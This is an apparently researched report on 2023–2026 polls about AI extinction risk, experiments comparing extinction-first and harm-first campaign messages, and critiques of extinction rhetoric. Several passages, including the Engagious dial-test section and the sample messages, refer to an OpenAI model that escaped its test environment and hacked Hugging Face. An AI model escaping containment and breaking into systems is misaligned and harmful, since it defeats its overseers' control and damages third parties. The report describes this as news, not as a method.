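| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | How likely AI is to cause human extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 |
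| Future of Life Institute (campaign group) | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | How likely advanced AI is to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards | About two-thirds put the chance at 61% or more |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
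| Politico/Public First | 13–15 Sept 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 Sept 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 Sept 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
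| Quinnipiac | 24–27 Sept 2026 | 1,202 adults | How concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 Oct 2026 | 2,545 adults | How great the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Polls from advocacy groups need some care, because what they tell respondents can affect the answers. The Future of Life Institute described "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI to participants before asking for their views. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, reports that 78% of 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation. The question mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, which makes the standards sound hard to refuse. But Quinnipiac, which is not an advocacy group,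 found that 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development.

A poll's wording probably affects its results more than who funds it. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57% of respondents would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% if the alternative came with safeguards.

### How 9% and 73% can both be accurate

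The same person could fall outside Rethink Priorities' 9% and inside Quinnipiac's 73% without contradicting herself or changing her mind. A woman who thinks AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, mostly after 2050, would probably tell Rethink Priorities that extinction within ten years is not at all likely. She could also tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

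Part of the gap comes from the time horizon. When Rethink Priorities extended the period from 10 years to 50, the share rose from 9% to 22% among the same people. A YouGov poll from around the same time set no deadline, and 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. We can't attribute all of the difference between 22% and 44% to the missing deadline, because YouGov also used a different sample and different answer options.

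Asking about concern instead of likelihood made almost no difference to YouGov's totals in 2023, when 44% thought extinction likely and 46% were concerned about it. It would be reasonable to expect a larger gap, since it makes sense to worry about an event with a 2% chance if the event is bad enough, but many people may answer both questions from the same general feeling about AI. Quinnipiac's wording is also easier to agree with than YouGov's, because a technology that "could potentially threaten" survival might not end it.

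Much of the remaining difference between the polls comes from their answer scales. Of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned, nearly half were only "somewhat" concerned. If we count only the stronger answers, the autumn 2026 polls give similar results: 38% were very concerned (Quinnipiac), 37% called the risk significant or almost certain (Politico), and 33% saw a high risk (ABC). About a third of American adults, or slightly more, seem to have regarded the danger as serious.

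The polls are also more than three years apart. To isolate the effect of time, we can use YouGov's polls, which asked the same question in 2023 and 2026. Over that period, concern about AI ending humanity rose 19 points among liberals and fell one point among conservatives. The rise across the whole public was therefore probably under 19 points, much less than the 64-point gap between 9% and 73%, though YouGov's 2026 figures may miss some of the alarm in September 2026.

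In October 2025, 53% of adults told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, but about eight months later only 27% of registered voters told The Argument that extinction was likely. This 26-point gap is harder to explain, though registered voters are a somewhat different group and the surrounding questions may have mattered. Because both polls asked about likelihood, a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on any single poll.

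### Trends over time

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI is rare, because most surveys capture a single moment. YouGov's extinction question is an exception, and the level of concern it records has risen and fallen. Concern was 46% in April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, although it was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. It was 37% in March 2025, and YouGov reported another rise later that year.

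General unease about AI, by contrast, rose sharply and then levelled off. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 52% again in June 2026.

The warnings of September 2026 had little effect on these broader attitudes. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the margin of error.

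Fear of extinction may have risen more. The summary in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid change, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain. But Quinnipiac's 73% does not show a rise from Rethink Priorities' 9%.

### The party split

The share of American liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

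Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026, the share had fallen to 49% among Republicans and risen to 56% among Democrats. The change came mostly from conservative Republicans, among whom it fell 14 points, and liberal Democrats, among whom it rose 18 points. Since Pew asks about daily life, some Republicans may have become more comfortable using AI without changing their minds about extinction.

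Perhaps people are more suspicious of a powerful technology when the other party is in office. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021, under a Democratic president, and Democrats were more worried in 2026, under a Republican one. Donald Trump has also promoted AI development and called warnings about it a "hoax", which would divide the parties in the same way. The polls can't separate these explanations.

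The size of the partisan split depends on how strong an answer the pollster counts. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks these figures down further. In each group, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and the largest difference was in the "significant" category, chosen by 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. ABC found a wider gap in October, when 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, but CBS reported that views on AI didn't closely follow partisanship.

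The parties are closer on regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March, found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. When ABC asked a similar question in October, after the alarm in September, the figures were nearly the same, at 80% and 54%.

Annenberg also asked whether Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. Although that 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey, it is better evidence of partisan division in American politics than of agreement on AI.

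The polls show no consistent relationship between age and concern about AI. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 73% of voters over 65 put the risks of AI ahead of its promise, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the ABC poll, however, adults under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society.

### Worry without priority

The Argument's poll is the most useful one on salience because it asked the same voters about their beliefs and their priorities. Of those 3,008 people, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

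The same figures suggest that fear of extinction isn't why voters prioritize AI. About 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. This means roughly a third of those who named AI expected extinction, not much more than the 27% of all voters who did. Rounding makes the one-third estimate very uncertain, but most people who ranked AI highly probably had jobs or other harms in mind.

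Other polls had similar results. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk to jobs, while extinction came last of the five dangers reported. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that everyday worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting it to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. It suggested that people can picture the end of humanity less easily than losing a job, which they may also feel they can do something about.

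Few people name AI when Gallup asks an open question about their country's biggest problem. In its 2025 survey of 107 countries, an average of 23% named the economy, more than twice the share for any other issue. About a third of Americans named politics and government, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026). At the end of October 2026, weeks after warnings about AI had filled the news, voters' leading priorities for the midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

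Salience can change quickly, however. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. On this view, voters treat AI as a theoretical danger until it affects them. The poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

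### Other dangers and other countries

AI ranked low among possible causes of extinction when pollsters compared them in 2023. Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. A pandemic got 8%, and AI got 4%, less than an asteroid impact. Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to pick AI (6% versus 3%). YouGov had people rate each cause separately and also found nuclear weapons at the top, with AI below asteroids but above infertility and an alien invasion.

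These rankings predate most of the publicity about AI, and the order may be different now. They are also a poor measure of concern about engineered pathogens, because the pandemic category doesn't separate them from natural ones. YouGov has asked a broader question about whether any technology will end the human race, and 41% of Americans were concerned. That number should be at least as high as concern about AI alone, which was 46% in 2023. The difference may be due to the surveys' different dates, but people may also find it easier to worry about a named technology than about technology in general.

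In autumn 2026, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita commissioned an SW Research survey on whether AI was a threat to humanity. *Polacy obawiają się tej technologii. Sondaż nie pozostawia złudzeń*, the newspaper's article on the results, reports that 58.5% said yes, 24.7% said no and the rest had no opinion. The share who said yes is close to the 63% of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll, but a yes-or-no question doesn't separate people who fear fake videos from people who fear extinction.

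### Counting mentions and actions

By autumn 2026 AI was a subject of ordinary politics. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz drawing on the Washington Post, describes AI and data centres as important themes in the race for governor of Ohio and in the Senate races in Ohio and Michigan. But those arguments were largely about whether to build data centres, which two-thirds of Americans opposed. A researcher who counted speeches containing the words "artificial intelligence" would therefore greatly overstate how often candidates discussed human survival. A better method would be to count words such as "extinction" and then read a sample of the speeches to see whether the speakers were endorsing the idea or mocking it.

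In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction sincerely believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

It is harder to find people acting on their concern about existential risk. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey where 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Continued use is weak evidence that the fear is insincere, because each person who gave up chatbots would lose something and do almost nothing to reduce the risk. SmarterArticles, however, presents it as a puzzle that people say machines may destroy them and then go on using them.

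Votes would be better evidence. A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, says that more than half of young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity, but green parties in Europe had seen no great surge in support. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, so even a sincere fear of extinction can have little effect on an election result.

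## What to say: experiments on messages about extinction

People who want the public to take existential risk seriously disagree about what to say first. Some say outright that a technology could kill everyone. Others start with a proximate harm, meaning one that is present, concrete and close to the audience's life, such as a lost job or a chatbot that hurts a child. They mention extinction later or not at all. The recent experiments on this choice concern AI, but older research on frightening messages is also relevant.

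### The case for each opening

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people should say what they believe because listeners take their cue from the speaker. In his view, a speaker who brings up extinction apologetically teaches listeners that the idea is embarrassing, and they are more likely to take it seriously if it is stated plainly.

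The opening may also affect what the public asks for. Parents alarmed about chatbots might be satisfied with an age limit, and a town that objects to a data centre might be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere. Neither outcome would stop anyone from building superintelligence. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, puts the existential danger at the centre of its appeal, as in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

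Blunt warnings have worked with some politicians. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a team of three at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

The post's author, a technology founder who is new to the field, still thinks extinction is the wrong way to start with the general public. Politicians respond to voters who write letters and turn up at meetings, and in the author's view voters do that over electricity bills, children and jobs. People who find extinction far-fetched can also join campaigns on these issues. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, made a similar argument in Waging Nonviolence (2025). It noted that the news soon moved on after Geoffrey Hinton said he was worried about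 the end of humanity, and argued that the movement needed people who could describe the threats "in human terms".

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the most detailed case for starting with immediate harms. They work in advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they take extinction seriously. They hope laws against everyday harms will also help with the largest ones. A government that responds to a suicide linked to a chatbot might require safety tests before release, outside audits and whistleblower protections, and could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They admit that a campaign could stall at age restrictions, which is what the other side fears.

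An experiment can test which message makes people more willing to act and whether people believe a warning about extinction, but it can't settle whether a law about chatbots would lead to broader measures.

### What people say would move them to act

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, which they could all call important if they rated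 them one at a time. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least motivating equally often.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. The researchers slightly overstate this result when they call existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, because it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

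The method only compares the messages with one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. If a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 10%, the extinction message would lose most of the comparisons but still be worth using. Respondents also predicted their own behaviour, which people are not very good at.

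Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about extinction, and a single message can change a theme's result. In the mental health theme, one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. The other two averaged zero. A better-written message about extinction might also have done better than the three tested.

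Messages about weapons did best among the oldest respondents and Trump voters. Such weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people, so the problem with extinction messages may be less the scale of the threat than the lack of a familiar cause. People know what a bomb or a plague does, but they find it harder to picture how software would kill them.

Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, and registered its plans in advance. Participants read about a harm from AI, and the lab then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harms scored highest at 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and extinction lowest at 14. By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also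 more willing to act when the harm was happening now or threatened others they felt responsible for.

The scores don't mean that people were seven times as willing to act on environmental harms as on extinction. The post doesn't explain the scale, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest harm at 100 and measured the others against it. Extinction was the weakest and scored 14, so the lab can't have set the weakest harm at zero. Zero might stand for people who read about no harm. In that case, if reading about the environment raised petition signing by ten percentage points, reading about extinction raised it by 1.4. If the environment raised it by only two points, the figure for extinction would be about 0.3, and all the differences in the ranking would be small. Or the index might average several measures, with extinction last overall but not on all of them.

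The petition figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show how many people signed after reading about extinction. In a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, the lab had described experiments with eight groups and planned to measure actions such as signing a petition and joining a campaign separately for each message. If it kept to eight groups, each had about 430 people, enough to detect a large difference in signing but not a small one.

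Extinction came last in both studies, and the result is more convincing because the researchers worked in different countries and used different methods. Jobs came first in America but ranked in the middle in Britain. People in the American focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. That would help explain why a subject that worries so many people did less well in the British trial, which measured action. The studies don't show which proximate harm makes the best message, because the American test had no environmental theme and the British one did not cover children and AI companions.

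A preregistered online experiment from November 2025 also supports the environmental result. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, reported that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also compares real campaigns. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, PauseAI's biggest protest so far, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania, and the developers lost. This is a poor comparison, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The march was also not purely about extinction. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with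 AI's existing harms, and each supplied about half of the marchers. A campaign against a data centre also has the advantage of a specific building to stop and a council that can stop it.

### Whether people believe the warning

People may not act on the risk of extinction because they don't believe in it, or because they do but see nothing they can do about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured belief before and after a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

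About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies continue largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, but this exaggerates the change, because 61% of participants gave the same answer both times and the average rose by only six points, from about 51% to 57%.

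People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more:

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | –4 points |

There were only ten experts, so the fall in the last row represents two people. The study had no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering the same question twice, or of sitting for an hour in a room full of people who seem worried. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that participants may have felt some pressure to give higher answers, although the survey was anonymous. Half the audience isn't in the results, and people who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill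 in a second survey. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, and his book was the one being discussed.

The study's biggest limitation is its audience. These people chose to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and before it began they already gave extinction or disempowerment about even odds. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. So the study shows that a blunt argument can persuade willing listeners who haven't heard much of it before. It provides little evidence about people who would rather avoid the subject, and no evidence about whether those who changed their minds acted on it.

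*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, concerns less willing listeners. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences persuade them and which put them off. Engagious ran two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

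The script that worked in every group began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then moved to an emerging problem, the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. After that it covered future dangers, including AI threatening humans by itself, and ended with specific laws.

Engagious discovered by accident that its script needed the Hugging Face example. In July, the script had gone straight from current problems to catastrophe, and its evidence was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. As details of the Hugging Face break-in emerged, the firm replaced the executives' worries with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard the story, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like scaremongering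 in July now seemed possible.

This is useful evidence about what makes a warning credible, but weak evidence about what to mention first. The firm had decided beforehand to begin with current problems, and its summary includes no script that began with extinction and gives no sample sizes. Between the rounds, the firm also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film. The break-in probably accounted for most of the effect, but the firm didn't test each change separately.

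In the first round, participants supported all six proposed laws whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Someone who only wants those laws could therefore campaign without mentioning extinction. This approach wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to ban superintelligence, because it's hard to explain such a ban without saying what superintelligence might do.

### Why extinction messages might fail

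Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with information unconnected to their own lives. The researchers say they inferred these explanations from work in other fields and did not test them on messages about AI.

The idea that people avoid thinking about death comes from terror management theory, which is not firmly established. According to the theory, we defend ourselves against reminders that we will die by clinging to our existing view of the world and rejecting the message. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should then attract attention but fail to persuade. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results in 17 laboratories, although some of the theory's supporters dispute the analysis. None of the 15 near-newcomers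 at Harvard lowered their estimate after an hour of hearing about human extinction, though people who strongly avoid the subject probably did not attend.

Research on fear appeals, messages that frighten people to change what they do, is a more direct test. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average the messages worked, with a standardised effect of 0.29, so a typical person who received the frightening message ended up further in the intended direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message told people what they could do about the danger (0.43 compared with 0.21). The researchers looked for conditions in which fear backfired and found none.

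Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, set a stricter standard, accepting only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and that measured behaviour rather than intentions. In the few that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when the message also made people feel capable of responding. The two reviews differ on whether fear has any effect by itself, but both found that it works better when the message offers an action people can take.

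So feeling powerless may be a bigger obstacle than hearing about death. Anti-smoking advertisements also mention death, but they tell smokers to quit, which lowers their risk. A typical warning about AI and extinction gives listeners nothing to do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests something similar when it describes extinction as a story in which nobody is left to rescue.

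To test whether an extinction message works better when it suggests a realistic action, researchers could simply show people the same message with and without the suggestion. The result is hard to predict because most fear appeal research concerns health, where people can protect themselves. People know that emailing a legislator barely changes the odds of extinction, so suggesting it might help only if they believe that many others will do the same.

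Different kinds of fear may also have different effects. In Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions*, 418 people in Britain reported how they felt at that moment. Those who felt fearful were more likely to support climate policies, while those who felt dread were less likely to. This is a correlation, and the feelings needn't have been about the climate. But if people feel dread when they expect the worst and can't prevent it, an extinction message without a remedy seems more likely to produce dread than fear.

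Exponential growth bias is better established, but it explains less. If an AI system can complete tasks that take a person an hour, and that length doubles every four months, it will be able to complete 64-hour tasks after two years. Someone who sees the first doubling, from one hour to two, and expects another hour every four months would guess seven. This could make people reject a forecast that AI will soon become dangerous. But a message doesn't have to mention growth rates, and Jacob Coxon's just gave a deadline. The bias also can't explain why people would ignore the danger of nuclear war, which doesn't depend on doubling. And the bias can be partly corrected. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus cases were growing, and that correcting the mistake increased support for social distancing.

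The third explanation, the self-reference effect, comes from memory research, which found that people remember a word better when asked whether it describes them. That doesn't show that a message about themselves will make them write to a legislator. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*. They tested 17 ways of motivating action on 7,624 people, and those that emphasised social relevance did the most to get people to share news articles. This fits the British trial, where concern for others was associated with action.

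Trippenbach and colleagues find an example of self-reference in online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and this time searches for "AI regulation" rose too. The researchers think parents could imagine losing a child this way. But any widely covered lawsuit that raises a question of regulation might have had the same effect, and search data can't distinguish between these explanations.

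A related idea is that people respond more to a single named victim than to a large number of victims. In the best-known experiment, *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people five dollars and invited them to donate some to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Adding the statistics seemed to remove most of the extra sympathy for Rokia. If this applied to AI, mentioning eight billion deaths alongside one child's story would weaken the story's effect.

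Campaigners often cite this result, but they should do so more carefully. Lee and Feeley (2016) reviewed the experiments on identifiable victims and found a very small average effect, a correlation of 0.05. Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated parts of the original study with about a thousand people, using hypothetical donations, and found no effect. A named child can still make a danger easier to understand, but campaigners shouldn't expect the name alone to double the response.

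### Whether the results survive September 2026

All of these tests took place before Coxon's resignation made extinction a top news story. They can't show how people respond now, and some of the arguments based on them need revising.

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that three years of prominent warnings had failed to produce a mass movement, and that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about extinction. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, two of whose four writers work at that foundation, describes the concern as steady at around 60%. The figures probably come from different questions, so neither is much evidence of a trend.

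Coxon's warning about extinction attracted attention in September 2026, although it began with neither jobs nor children. But these experiments did not measure attention, and in the October ABC poll extinction still ranked well below hacking and job losses. The ranking of themes has therefore probably survived, even if the gaps between them have shrunk.

The Hugging Face break-in has also weakened the claim that extinction by AI lacks any precedent. Trippenbach and colleagues anticipated a similar objection about *The Day After* and replied that audiences in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. By the same reasoning, a real case of an AI system escaping and attacking a company should make warnings about AI easier to believe, as Engagious saw in August.

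That effect may be smaller now. Most of Engagious's participants were hearing about the break-in for the first time, and people who already know the story are less likely to be surprised by it. At Harvard, participants who already knew a great deal about the subject moved by just three points. Since August, President Trump has also called the warnings a hoax, so conservatives may be harder to persuade than they were in the dial tests. I expect a new test would find extinction messages more familiar and more partisan than before, but this is a guess.

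### One message with two openings

The two messages below are for American readers in autumn 2026. They contain the same sentences in a different order, with small changes to join them up. A campaign could send each message to a random half of its mailing list and count how many people in each half email their representative. This would test the effect of the opening more directly than any of the experiments above.

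Extinction first:

> AI could kill everyone on Earth. Today's systems can't, but companies are racing to build far more powerful ones. A senior scientist at Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills us all within the next decade at more than 10%. It sounds like science fiction. But in July, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. A company can also put an AI companion on your child's phone without any independent expert checking that it is safe. Congress can require independent safety tests before companies release AI systems. Email your representative today and ask for that law.

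Children first:

> A company can put an AI companion on your child's phone without any independent expert checking that it is safe. In July, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. AI could kill everyone on Earth. Today's systems can't do this, but companies are racing to build far more powerful ones. A senior scientist at Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills us all within the next decade at more than 10%. Congress can require independent safety tests before companies release AI systems. You can email your representative today to ask for that law.

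The wording of the last sentence draws on another experiment. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) report a randomised trial of calls to climate action, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. They advise telling people to act rather than asking them to.

| Choice | Finding behind it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
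| Open with extinction | At Harvard, most people with little knowledge of the argument raised their estimate after a blunt talk (Kestin and Soares) | The audience chose to come, and there was no control group |
| Open with a child | Messages about children scored well, and varied less than any other theme (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Respondents only predicted what would move them |
| Use children rather than jobs | Jobs scored higher, but people in focus groups seldom linked their own job to politics (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Environmental harms came top in Britain, and the American test left them out |
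| Describe the July break-in | The example made future dangers believable to conservatives as well as liberals (Engagious) | Many readers now know the story |
| Admit that it sounds like science fiction | The more successful second script did so (Engagious) | The firm changed other parts of the script too |
| Cite a scientist rather than a chief executive | Executives' warnings did not convince conservatives (Engagious) | The choice between a scientist and a journalist hardly mattered in another experiment (Brodeur) |
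| Say that today's systems can't do it | None. It is true, and leaving it out would mislead people | It may make the danger seem less urgent |
| Ask for one specific law | Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" (Engagious) | The summary gives no sample sizes |
| End with one thing to do today | Fear appeals work better with a feasible action, and better for one-off actions than repeated ones (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | Most of the research concerns health, where people can protect themselves |
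| Write "email", not "will you email?" | Tell people to act rather than asking them (Shreedhar and colleagues) | The trial concerned local climate action |

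## How public debate about extinction goes wrong

A message about extinction can persuade people and still do harm. Critics say such talk distracts from present problems, helps the companies that build the technology, presents guesses as probabilities, makes people give up, and lets a small group define the danger for everyone else. Most of these critics are talking about AI, but some of the best evidence comes from nuclear and climate campaigns.

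### Distraction from present harms

Legislators and regulators have limited time and staff, so the more they spend on superintelligence, the less they have for problems such as software that wrongly refuses someone a mortgage. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) makes this complaint. It also argues that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it and weakens the case for regulating it.

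Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that work on extinction and work on AI's present harms can't easily coexist. They wrote this position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people. Part of their argument is that some advocates of work on extinction multiply its probability by the number of people who might live in the future. On that method, a 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives counts as ten billion deaths, more than the present population of the world, so it outweighs any violation of people's rights today. This part of the argument applies only to people who do the multiplication, and not, for example, to a senator who fears for her grandchildren but also cares about mortgages.

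In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about other harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a consistent New York Times style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

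The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
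| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | –0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one result supports the idea that discussing extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter slightly less (–0.42). The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not appear in the larger third study. In that study, people in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

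These are good experiments, but they measure what individuals think just after reading five headlines, whereas AlgorithmWatch is worried about budgets and legislative time. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the result does not show whether such discussion affects agenda-setting, funding or regulatory attention.

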